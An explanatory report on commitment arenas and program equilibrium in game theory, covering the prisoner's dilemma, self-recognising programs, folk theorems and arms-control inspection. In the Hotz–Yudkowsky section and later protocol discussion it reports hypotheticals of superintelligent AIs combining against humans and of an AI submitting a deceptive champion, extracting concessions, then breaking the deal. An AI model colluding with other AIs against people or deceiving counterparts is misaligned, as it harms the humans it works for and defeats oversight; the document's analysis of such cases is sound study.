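# Commitment arenas: cooperation through submitted programs and a binding verdict

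## Why parties who cannot predict each other fail to cooperate

A commitment arena is a proposed arrangement for parties who would gain from cooperating but cannot tell what the other side will do. Each party submits a program to act for it, a neutral environment runs the programs against each other, and the parties carry out the result. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Game theorists have studied the problem it addresses since 1950, mostly through one small game, the prisoner's dilemma.

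### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs represent everything a player cares about in an outcome. If Row cares at all about Column's welfare, Row's payoffs already include that.

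If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. Column's position is the same, so two players who each do what is best for themselves get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Neither has to guess anything about the other, because each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out.

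Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5. Some theorists, including Ken Binmore and Robert Sugden, conclude that rational cooperation in this game is impossible. They are right about the game exactly as written. Getting rational players to cooperate requires changing the game by giving them new moves, information or consequences.

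Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, first tested the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted by a prosecutor to confess. Other situations have the same structure. Two traders would each like to keep their own goods and receive the other's, and two rival states would each like to be the only one armed. The players, called *principals* here, may be people, firms, states or AI systems. A principal is the party whose interests are at stake, as distinct from a lawyer, envoy or program that acts for it.

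### Promises, with and without conditions

A promise to cooperate does little by itself, for a reason David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens a day before the other. Both would be better off if each helped the other with the harvest. But once the first farmer has received help, returning it takes a day's labour and brings him nothing further. In the payoffs above, he gets 3 if he returns the help and 5 if he doesn't, so he doesn't. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help him in the first place, so both lose their harvests.

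The farmers lack a commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that others can rely on. If the farmer with the early corn could bind himself to return the favour, the neighbour would get 3 by helping and 1 by staying at home, so he would help. The binding promise works here because the farmers act in turn, and everyone knows whether the neighbour came by the time the promise falls due.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players act simultaneously, and an unconditional commitment to cooperate hurts the player who makes it. Suppose Row irrevocably binds itself to cooperate and Column accepts proof of this. Column then gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it defects and Row gets 0. Stronger proof makes Row's position worse, because it removes any doubt that might have kept Column from defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program that always cooperates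 likewise gets the lowest payoff whenever it meets one that can recognise and exploit it.

So each principal would like to say "I will if you will". In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) write that this is what the prisoners intuitively want, and that the difficulty is making it precise. Part of the difficulty is logical. If both players resolve to do whatever the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which. If one resolves to copy the other while the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both resolutions. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* concludes more generally that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent, though its model of partial transparency is consistent and does produce conditional cooperation.

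Nigel Howard, probably the first person to study such strategies systematically, avoided the circularity by ranking them in levels. The lowest level contains the plain choices, to cooperate or to defect. At the second level, a player chooses a response to the other's plain choice, such as imitating it. At the third, the opponent chooses a response to that response. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium in which one player imitates, and the other cooperates with an imitator and defects against anyone else. If the imitator switched to plain defection, the opponent would defect too, and the imitator's payoff would fall from 3 to 1. If the opponent defected, the imitator would copy the defection, and the opponent's payoff would also fall to 1. This solution assumes that each player can see the other's intention and count on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone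 should expect a player to keep an intention once dropping it is profitable, and how the players would settle who imitates and who responds.

A little arithmetic shows what a player would have to know. Let *p* be the chance that the other side cooperates if this player cooperates, and *q* the chance that it cooperates if this player defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* on average and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so cooperation pays only when

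3*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

If the other side's choice does not depend on the player's own, *p* equals *q* and the inequality cannot hold, however likely the other side is to cooperate. Even against an opponent who cooperates nine times in ten regardless, the player does better by defecting. But if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, cooperating brings 2.7 and defecting 1.4. The player therefore needs to know how the other's choice depends on its own, not just what the other is likely to do.

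Some philosophers think that resemblance alone can connect the players' choices. A player facing an exact copy of itself might cooperate, reasoning that the copy will make the same choice. With the payoffs used here, this argument holds whenever the chance of a match exceeds five in seven, or about 71%. Opponents reply that the player's choice does not cause the copy's, and that defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The dispute is unresolved, but even if the argument is sound, it helps only players who already know that they think alike, which strangers do not.

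### The Hotz–Yudkowsky disagreement

On 15 August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer known for breaking the security of consumer devices, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent proponent of the view that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated the debate on YouTube. Much of the debate was about whether several such AIs would combine against humans or fight one another. Hotz expected them to fight, while Yudkowsky expected them to combine because they would see how much a fight wastes, badly want to avoid it, and be clever enough to find a way.

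The next day Hotz, who blogs as geohot, framed the disagreement as whether superintelligent AIs could both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Yudkowsky thought they could. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz was "99% sure" that this was impossible for two complex systems in the real world with limited time. He calls the short post speculative, and the 99% is only his own confidence, but his objections would be a problem for any pair of principals, human or otherwise.

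One obstacle is complexity. Hotz expected advanced AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge arrays of numbers that nobody can read as a chain of reasons. He granted that MIRI had shown cooperation to be possible for "modal agents", idealised programs that decide by proving statements about each other, but he could not see how practical AIs would prove such things. His doubt has some theoretical support. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave in the same way. This rules out a method that works on every pair of programs, but a particular program written with a reader in mind might still be quite easy to analyse.

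When a mind is too complicated to read, watching its behavior may not be enough to predict it. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) uses a coin game to show that watching can fail even with very simple players. Every day A and B each show heads or tails. If the coins match, B buys A a treat, and if they differ, A buys B one. The treat depends on the combination (an ice cream cone for two heads, a milk shake for two tails), and neither player knows how much the other likes each treat. Suppose A comes to expect tails from B. A's best reply is to show tails with certainty. If B is any good at prediction, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's forecast is wrong.

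Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when it values heads and tails exactly equally, and when preferences are drawn from a continuous range of values, the chance of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young used this to prove that, in a class of repeated games, some player will with probability one never learn to predict its opponent, whatever learning rules the players use and however far ahead they look. Watching a rational party for long enough therefore does not always reveal how it chooses. The theorem does not apply to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which offers no past behaviour to learn from and where a rational opponent's move is easy to foresee.

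Deception is a separate problem that would remain even if the players had simple minds. The aim in this game, as Hotz put it, is to "convince your opponent to cooperate while you defect". A principal that intends to defect gets 1 if the other side sees through it and 5 if the other side believes it to be a conditional cooperator. It therefore has every reason to say what a real conditional cooperator would say, so such statements stop carrying information. The same is true of evidence that is easy to fake, such as a copy of source code other than the code that will run. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* rejects the suggestion that evolution would give players physical marks that reveal how they behave. If a mark won trust, defectors who could grow it would benefit from it most.

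That leaves inspection, in which each side lets the other check it. Hotz called access to his source code "the last thing" he would give someone he was negotiating with. Whoever can read a negotiator's code can look for the worst offer it would accept, or for an input that makes it misbehave. The best evidence that this fear stops real agreements comes from states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though they could usually reach the same balance of power at lower cost, because inspectors would see too much. Letting inspectors in could ease the fear of secret cheating, but a visit that confirms the absence of forbidden weapons at a base also shows how one might attack it.

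In one model of arms control, one state may arm secretly and the other may monitor it. Without inspections, a deal holds only if the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating would forfeit it, exceeds the expected gain from new weapons minus their cost. If the first state opens itself to inspection, cheating is more likely to be detected, so compliance is easier to secure. But inspections can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war, and if they improve them enough, that state will break the deal itself. Sometimes any level of openness that would reassure the monitoring state would also leave the inspected state too vulnerable.

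Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings whose arms races make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The other inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could verify without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. Rivals did agree to inspections in the rare cases where both sides judged the exposure mild.

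Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. To check that a run stayed under the agreed size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training. It could also learn from these how fast the country can mobilise its computers and which sites do national security work. Better analysis of the data would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that it can separate whether the other side complied from everything else in the data. Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone can achieve this against a hostile state.

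Hotz's objections all concern principals that must read each other directly. A principal could instead submit a program much simpler than itself, written so that others can analyse it, to an arena that reports only the decision. The question is whether two principals can, without reading each other, use an arena to turn "I will if you will" into a commitment both can rely on.

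## How an arena with submitted programs works

The arena proposal comes from online discussion of the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate. One forum commenter sided with Hotz, arguing that rival superintelligent AIs would have reason to lie to each other and that sharing source code would expose them to attack. Another commenter answered that the AIs need not share their own code. Each could write a separate negotiating program and submit it to an environment that runs the programs together and reveals only what they decide. The programs would reason about each other, while the AIs that wrote them could remain inscrutable. A similar comment added that this doesn't require superintelligence, since two companies could submit formal bylaws that negotiate with each other.

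This report calls a submitted program a "champion", but neither that nor "arena" is a standard term. Game theorists usually call the game a program game and the submissions "programs" or "commitment devices", while the forum comments call them "negotiators". The game is older than the debate. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, Caspar Oesterheld and the host Daniel Filan explain it with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes one dollar or gives the other player three. In the program game, each player instead chooses a computer program that makes this choice for them. The forum comments add that the players themselves never need to see each other's programs.

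### The protocol

The principals first agree on the rules: which actions a verdict can order, what language the champions use, how long each may run, and what happens if one crashes or never answers. They must also bind themselves, before the champions run, to carry out whatever verdict results. A principal that waits to see the verdict will accept only one it likes, so the other side will again have to predict what that principal will do without being able to read its mind.

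Each principal then submits a champion, and neither may change its choice after learning about the other's. A champion does not have to resemble its principal. A government or a very large AI system could submit ten lines of code, as long as the code determines what to do against any champion it might meet.

The arena gives each champion the text of the other. Row's champion, *p*, takes Column's champion, *q*, as input and outputs an action, written *p*(*q*). Column's champion outputs *q*(*p*). This removes the circularity in "I will if you will", because each champion responds to the other's text, which exists before either starts. The circularity can return if each champion works by running the other, though programmers have ways to avoid this.

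The arena announces only the two actions, so neither principal sees the other's champion or how it reached its output. The actions can still reveal something about a champion's text. Column could write a champion that defects whenever Row's text has a certain feature, then learn from the verdict whether the feature was there. The drawback for Column is that its own action then depends on whether Row's text has that feature.

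Finally, the principals do what the verdict orders. In a 2013 programming tournament that followed the earlier steps closely, each entrant submitted a function that received the opponent's source code and returned "C" or "D". But the organisers calculated the scores directly from those letters, so no entrant had a chance to disobey. The mathematical models make the same simplification by treating a program's output as its player's action.

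### A trade from submission to verdict

Suppose Row and Column are traders in different countries, and each wants the other's goods. Cooperating means shipping one's own goods and defecting means keeping them. The payoffs are the same as before. Both traders submit the same champion, *M*:

> If the other champion's text is identical to mine, ship. Otherwise, keep.

The arena gives each copy of *M* the other's text. Both find a match and output "ship", so the verdict is that both traders should ship, and each gets 3 if both obey.

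The table shows whether Row could do better with a different champion when Column submits *M* and both traders obey the verdict.

| Row submits | Row must | Column must | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | ship | ship | 3 | 3 |
| A champion that always ships | ship | keep | 0 | 5 |
| A champion that always keeps | keep | keep | 1 | 1 |

Row could submit something far more sophisticated, but any text other than *M* makes Column's champion output "keep". Row then gets 0 or 1, depending on what its own champion does. Column is in the same position, so neither trader can gain by changing only its own champion. This makes the pair a program equilibrium. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is Row's payoff when Row does *a* and Column does *b*, the condition for Row is

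*u*(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)) ≥ *u*(*p′*(*q*), *q*(*p′*)) for every program *p′*,

and a matching condition holds for Column. The replacement *p′* appears twice on the right because changing Row's program can change Column's action as well as Row's, which cannot happen in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike an unconditional promise to ship, *M* gives Column no chance to profit by keeping its goods, because Row ships only if Column has submitted *M* too. But cooperation is not guaranteed. Two champions that always keep are also a program equilibrium, since nothing Row submits can change what Column's champion does. Even when both traders submit *M*, a single extra space in one copy makes both champions keep, so the traders must agree on the exact text in advance or use champions that check what a program does instead of how it is written.

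### Why a champion can be readable when its principal is not

The proposal relies on the fact that a program's output depends on the program and its inputs, not on who submitted it or why. If an honest trader and a swindler both submit *M*, the arena will return the same verdict for both. Anyone can predict what the swindler's champion will do by reading the two sentences that make up *M*, without knowing anything about the swindler.

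A participant in another forum discussion doubted this. If a huge, messy agent builds a small, understandable one, deciding whether to accept the small agent's offers seemed to them just as hard as understanding its maker, because the maker produced it. Someone replied that the maker's motives explain why it chose this program and whether it will give the program any power, but do not change what the program computes. This reply is correct, and reading a champion is enough to predict the verdict. But as the doubter immediately pointed out, it does not show whether the principal will act on that verdict.

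An arena addresses much of Hotz's case against cooperation. He objected that MIRI's results stipulate algorithms with "read-access" to each other's source code. An arena keeps that stipulation but applies it only to the champions, so negotiators never have to hand over their own code. Complexity is also less of a problem, because each side analyses a program written to be analysed. An arena also prevents a principal from showing one program and running another, as it could when negotiating directly, because the arena runs the same text that the other champion reads.

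All this requires the champion to be self-contained. If it consults its principal halfway through or reads a private file, its output again depends on something nobody else can analyse. Even a short program that anyone can read can be hard to predict. For example, a few lines of code could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture in arithmetic and cooperate only if they find one. Predicting what this program will do may require settling the conjecture.

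The commenter who proposed the arena thought principals would want to submit readable champions, and this is right when the opponent is cautious. If Column's champion ships only when it can establish that Row's champion will ship too, Row gets at most 1 with an unreadable champion but can get 3 with a readable conditional cooperator. If Column's champion instead ships when it can't read the other program, Row can submit an unreadable champion that keeps its goods, and get 5. Readability alone doesn't protect a champion either, since one that always ships is very easy to read but gets 0 against *M*.

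### Small contracts between large agents

Other forum comments generalize the idea to a *contract*, a computation to which two or more parties each give some influence over their actions. Laws, social norms and moral principles are everyday examples. Each governs only a narrow part of people's behaviour, but does so in the same way for many people, so they can rely on one another in that part.

The advantage of a contract is that it can be far simpler than the parties to it. Two very complicated agents may be unable to model each other, or even themselves, and still both understand a small procedure perfectly. If both let the procedure decide, neither has to predict the other's whole mind. An arena running two champions is a contract of this kind, though an unusual one, because each party writes part of it separately.

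The parties must give up their influence before they know what the contract will decide. When choosing whether to join, they can consider its general character, such as which actions it covers and how it treats the two sides, but they cannot make their obedience depend on what it decides. The comments suggest that this would also discourage the parties from racing each other to commit to aggressive demands, since each has already agreed to follow a result that nobody has computed yet.

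A contract also has to account for how much influence it has over each party. Suppose that Column will follow the verdict and Row will not. If the procedure ignores this and the verdict is that both traders should ship, Column will lose its goods. Under a procedure that accounts for it, Column would keep them. Narrow scope helps limit such losses, because a trader can yield control over one shipment without yielding control over its business. The parties can add further contracts over time.

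These comments are a sketch, with no theorem or experiment behind them. Their examples of laws and norms show that simple shared rules can coordinate complicated people. The examples are weaker evidence that parties will yield influence unconditionally, because courts punish people who break laws and neighbours often punish people who break norms.

### One machine, two copies or none

The simplest arena is a single machine that neither principal controls. Each principal sends its champion to the machine, and only the machine's operator could see both champions. Both principals have to trust this one operator, who could leak a champion, replace it, or announce a false verdict.

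Rivals with no neutral operator might try to build one. One suggestion is that they design a machine together and then use a "split and choose" procedure to check that it is the one they deployed. In a procedure of this kind, one side might build several supposedly identical machines and let the other choose which to take apart.

Another suggestion relies on timing. Alice, who knows exactly how Carol's processor works, writes a program that takes ten seconds to unpack itself on that processor. The program then generates a secret and uses it to begin an encrypted exchange with Alice. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulation of the processor would have needed 20, Alice can conclude that the program probably ran on the real hardware. She would be wrong if Carol had secretly commissioned altered chips or had a faster simulator than Alice knew about.

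The principals could instead each run an identical copy of the arena on their own machines. If both copies are deterministic and receive the same two champions, they produce the same verdict, and neither side has to trust the other's computer. The rules must keep differences between the machines from affecting the verdict. A time limit in seconds, for example, might let a champion finish on Row's fast computer but not on Column's slow one, which could produce different verdicts. A limit on the number of computing steps avoids this. If the champions need random numbers, the two copies can share one list of them.

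Unless some form of encryption protects the champions, running copies requires each principal to hold the other's champion and lets it study that champion for as long as it likes. This matters a great deal if a champion contains the lowest price its principal would accept, but hardly matters for *M*, whose text contains no information about the trader who submits it. The principals must also fix their choices before they exchange texts, or the one who receives the other's champion first could write its own in response.

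In the most abstract form, nobody runs the arena. Each party works out what a shared procedure would decide and acts on that. This could in principle work between parties who cannot communicate, so the forum comments connect it with what they call acausal coordination, meaning coordination without causal contact. But each party must know enough about the other to identify a procedure that both will use.

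A short story from the same online discussions shows how awkward that can be. Alice and Bob, who cannot talk, each design a program that has the other program's source code. Alice's program simulates a negotiation between the two and is set to follow the result. Bob's program first simulates a different negotiation, then finds that Alice's program would not follow that result. It recovers only because Bob gave it a fallback tool for analysing Alice's program and working out which negotiation it does follow. The two programs then reach an agreement, but they cannot divide up the calculations. If they could communicate, they could pool their computing power, *A* and *B*, for a total of *A* + *B*. Because each must work through the whole problem alone, they are limited to the smaller of *A* and *B*.

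Errors are also harder to correct when nobody announces a verdict. Suppose Alice considers making a commitment but decides against it because she predicts that Bob would react badly. In fact, Bob would have cooperated. Alice never learns this, because she never made the commitment. Two excellent reasoners could therefore agree about everything they can check and still keep missing chances to cooperate. How often this would happen is an open question, since parties who lose valuable deals also have an incentive to improve their methods. A procedure as small as *M* leaves little room for disagreement about what it would do, but both parties must still think of using it.

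### What the protocol assumes

A real arena must run the submitted champions without altering them and report the result truthfully. This is hard to check, because someone who has read a program must still establish that the computer is running it, a difficulty programmers call the problem of "trusting trust". One participant in the debate's aftermath argued that a full solution would itself be a very powerful means of coordination. The participant imagined a world where a trusted third party supplies every computer with tamper-proof software that can sign a report of everything in the machine's memory. The objection is serious when rivals share no institutions, because the arena then presupposes much of the trust it is meant to supply. It matters less for two companies that already rely on the same courts and auditors. Even between rivals, checking one small machine for a single run should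 be easier than checking everything the other side owns.

The champions must also be able to read each other, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. Alice may write a commitment that seems clear when she analyzes it, but Bob, using methods shaped by different experience, may expect the opposite of what she intended. Principals can reduce this risk by including a restricted programming language and a common set of analysis tools in the rules they agree on.

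Each champion must serve its principal well, which is easy in the traders' case because *M* needs no information about how much either trader wants the goods. A champion that bargains over many possible deals does need such information, and if its author describes the principal's interests badly, the principal is bound to a bad result. The commenter who defended Hotz also imagined deliberate misuse, in which an AI submits a champion that contains no information about the AI's true goals, has it extract the largest possible concessions, and then breaks the agreement. The other champion can partly defend itself by reading the demands in the text and refusing them, but it has no defence against an AI that breaks the agreement.

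The remaining problem is obedience, which the commenter who proposed the arena called the main issue. Both principals must respect the verdict, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other will respect it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. When asked what would cause rival AIs to respect a verdict, the commenter replied that the argument assumed a legitimate negotiation and was meant only to show that security, lying and inscrutability need not prevent agreement. That is a fair defence of the argument, but it does not help the traders once the verdict is that both should ship. Unless something outside the payoffs holds them to the verdict, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, and each does better by keeping its goods.

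## Which outcomes an arena can support

Suppose for now that both principals will carry out any verdict. They are then playing a larger game than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each principal's move is to choose a program as its champion. Game theorists have shown that mutual cooperation can be stable in this larger game, as can mutual defection and a wide range of lopsided bargains.

### The game of choosing programs

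The condition that made the traders' champions a program equilibrium applies to any two-player game once the arena's rules fix which champions the principals may submit. If champions may randomise, it compares average payoffs.

The traders both submitted *M*, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each gets 3, and a principal who alone submits a different program gets at most 1. The proof relies only on the replacement differing from *M*, so even a cleverly written replacement can't get more than 1.

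Several people found this program independently. The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article. J. V. Howard reached the same result in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and learned of McAfee's article only when the paper was about to be printed. (He is not Nigel Howard, who ranked conditional strategies in levels.) Howard imagined a tournament of masked players who cannot recognise individuals but can read each other's programs. Suppose five copies of *M* and five programs that always defect all play each other once. With the payoffs used here, each copy of *M* scores 17, from four games at 3 and five at 1, while each defector scores 9.

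Howard first had to show that a program can recognise itself. A program cannot store a complete copy of its own text for comparison, because it would have to be longer than itself. Howard's solution is a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted list and that the rest is the same list in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. The BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them, and a final END.

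Ariel Rubinstein discussed games between programs in the 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz gave the idea its present name and a general theory. Tennenholtz traced it to John von Neumann's point in 1945 that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

Howard argued that two players with the same program are still two players with a dilemma to solve, because they need to share only the routine they use for this game and can differ in everything else. Cooperation doesn't require even a shared routine, since a programmer could write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

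### Commitments that settle nothing

*M* avoids a problem with many conditional promises. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate it with two retailers who sell the same product. Each advertises a price of $500 and promises to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If both kept their promises, each price would be $50 below the other, which is impossible. Letting the retailers adjust their prices step by step would not help, because the adjustments would never end, as Kalai and colleagues noted in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper.

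If two players each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. A commitment can therefore be sincere, and even enforceable in principle, without determining which action a player takes.

Kalai and colleagues avoid both failures by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment but not on the resulting action. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both retailers post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's *posted* price, both charge $450. Each has kept its promise, even though neither charges less than the other. The newspaper, or whoever sets the rules, must reject any advertisement that does not produce a definite price against every other permitted advertisement.

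An arena needs a guarantee that it will reach a verdict. Two programs that each wait for the other's decision, for example, might never produce one. Tennenholtz prevents this by permitting only programs without loops, which always finish. A principal who submits an invalid program gets a very bad payoff, and the others get very good ones, so nobody has a reason to submit an invalid program. Banning loops keeps the theory simple, but it excludes most of the programs that people write.

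*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) permits any program and instead discounts payoffs for running time. If a champion takes *t* steps, its principal's payoff is multiplied by δ*ᵗ*, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps reduce the payoff by about a thousandth. If a champion never stops, its principal gets nothing, and the opponent gets the best payoff its own action could have brought, discounted for time.

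An arena can also accept promises about actions and look for outcomes that satisfy them. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome "coherent" if the conditions in each player's program justify every decision that player makes. They give a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. Without it there may be none or several, and deciding whether any exists is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm always does it in polynomial time. An arena that works from texts doesn't need this search, because each champion's output is fixed once both texts are submitted.

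"Cooperation" in these models always means cooperation among the principals, so a well-defined commitment can still be bad for people outside the arena. For example, many shops promise to match a competitor's price. A shop that cuts its price then gains few of its rivals' customers, because the rivals' prices fall too. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant choice for every seller.

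### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

*M* produces one good result in one game. Tennenholtz generalised it to a *folk theorem*, a result showing that every feasible outcome that is good enough for each player can be an equilibrium. The best-known folk theorems concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where players punish a broken agreement in later rounds. In a program game, the punishment can happen in the same round, because a champion can respond to the wrong text before anyone acts.

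How good is good enough depends on each player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself when the others try to hold it down. For Row, this is

*v*₁ = min over Column's strategies of (max over Row's actions of *u*₁),

where *u*₁ is Row's payoff and Column's strategies include random mixtures of its actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column holds Row down by defecting. Row's best reply is to defect too, so its security level is 1, and so is Column's.

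Tennenholtz's theorem covers exactly the payoffs that give every player at least its security level and that the players can reach on average by choosing their actions independently, each with its own private randomness if necessary. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the theorem in this form and adds that it depends on restricting the permitted programs so that they all finish.

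To prove that such payoffs are attainable, Tennenholtz writes a longer version of *M*. Its text lists what each principal should do if everyone submits the same champion, and the strategy that would limit each principal's payoff if that principal submitted something else. A principal who deviates gets at most its security level, which is no better than its payoff from submitting the shared champion. The same construction works for any number of principals. They all submit the same text, and a label identifying each copy's principal lets the copies take different actions.

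With two players, no equilibrium can give a player less than its security level. Row can always submit a champion that ignores Column's text and plays Row's safest mixture of actions. This guarantees Row at least *v*₁ on average, whatever Column's champion does, so Row would replace any champion that brought it less.

The theorem makes no mention of fairness. Suppose both principals submit this champion:

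> If the other champion's text differs from mine, defect. If it is identical and I serve Row, defect with probability one half and otherwise cooperate. If it is identical and I serve Column, cooperate.

Row gets 5 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 4. Column gets 0 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 1.5. If Column submitted any other text, Row's champion would defect and Column would get at most 1. Row would also get at most 1 if it deviated. Neither can gain by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

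The table shows the range of outcomes an arena can support. Each row describes what identical champions do when they meet. The punishment for submitting any other text is mutual defection.

| What the champions do | Row's average | Column's average | Program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Row defects half the time, Column cooperates | 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Row defects two times in three, Column cooperates | 4⅓ | 1 | Yes, but Column gains nothing from it |
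| Row always defects, Column cooperates | 5 | 0 | No |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Column stays in the second arrangement because the 1.5 it gets there is better than the 1 it would get by changing its own champion. A fair deal would give Column 3, but both principals would have to change their champions to reach it. An equilibrium rules out only profitable changes by one principal at a time, so the possibility of a fair deal doesn't stop the second arrangement from being an equilibrium.

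### What shared randomness adds

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, independent choices are enough to reach every feasible average. In some other games they are not. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's security level is 2. The natural compromise is to flip a coin and let the winner fight while the loser relinquishes, which gives each player 5 on average. Players who randomise separately cannot do this. If each fights with probability *x*, each gets 2*x*² + 10*x*(1 − *x*) on average, which is at most 3⅛, when *x* is ⅝. More than half the time, both fight or both relinquish, and most or all of the prize is wasted. Under Tennenholtz's theorem, an equal division can therefore give each player at most 3⅛,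 whereas under the theorem of Kalai and colleagues it can give each player 5.

The *commitment folk theorem* applies to all two-player games with finitely many actions. It covers every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach with a shared random signal, as long as each player gets at least its security level. The players can produce the shared randomness themselves, without an outsider.

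Each principal submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. If the plans match, the arena adds the two numbers, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and uses the result to choose a pair of actions from the plan. Suppose the plan is that Row fights if the result is below 0.5 and Column fights otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Row fights. Column can't bias the result as long as Row picks its number at random, because the result is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever Column submits.

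If the plans differ, each principal carries out its fall-back action. In equilibrium, each principal picks this action at random, with probabilities that hold the other to its security level, so neither gains by submitting a different plan. A principal can also decline to commit and play the original game, in which case the other side's device cannot react to the action it chooses. Kalai and colleagues call their commitments voluntary for this reason.

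The lottery works only if neither principal sees the other's number before choosing its own. Otherwise Column could wait for Row's 0.7 and pick whatever number makes Column the winner. The principals could use sealed envelopes, or a mathematical substitute that Kalai and colleagues describe. Each principal publishes a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the outcome depends on whether both chose the same number of factors. Only the principal who built a number can feasibly tell how many factors it has, and that principal can easily reveal them later. An arena could also give both champions the same random numbers, as Cooper and colleagues assume in one of their models.

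Some punishments also require randomness, because they work only if the opponent cannot predict them. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, one player must choose unpredictably between two styles of fighting to limit the payoff of an opponent who profits from copying. If the text of that player's champion revealed the choice, the opponent's champion could read it and copy the style. The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues therefore cannot react to each other's fall-back actions. Tennenholtz's champions avoid the problem by randomising only when they run.

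Fortnow instead uses champions that contain no hidden randomness, which lowers the floor, the payoff a player can guarantee itself when punished. When a champion meets an unfamiliar text, it runs that program, finds which action it will take, and picks the most damaging reply. Suppose Row wins 1 if two coins match and Column wins 1 if they differ. A player who randomises in the ordinary game wins half the time, but if the opponent's champion can read the result of that randomisation, the player's guaranteed payoff is 0. Fortnow's theorem comes arbitrarily close to any average that shared randomness allows, down to this lower floor, provided that payoffs are never negative and each player has something to gain above its own floor. A more transparent arena can therefore support worse outcomes as well as better ones.

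These results also assume that the principals know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment theorem to principals with private information. The payoffs it covers must also give no principal a reason to act as though its private information were different. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds commitments that reveal private information only if the other side's commitment meets certain conditions.

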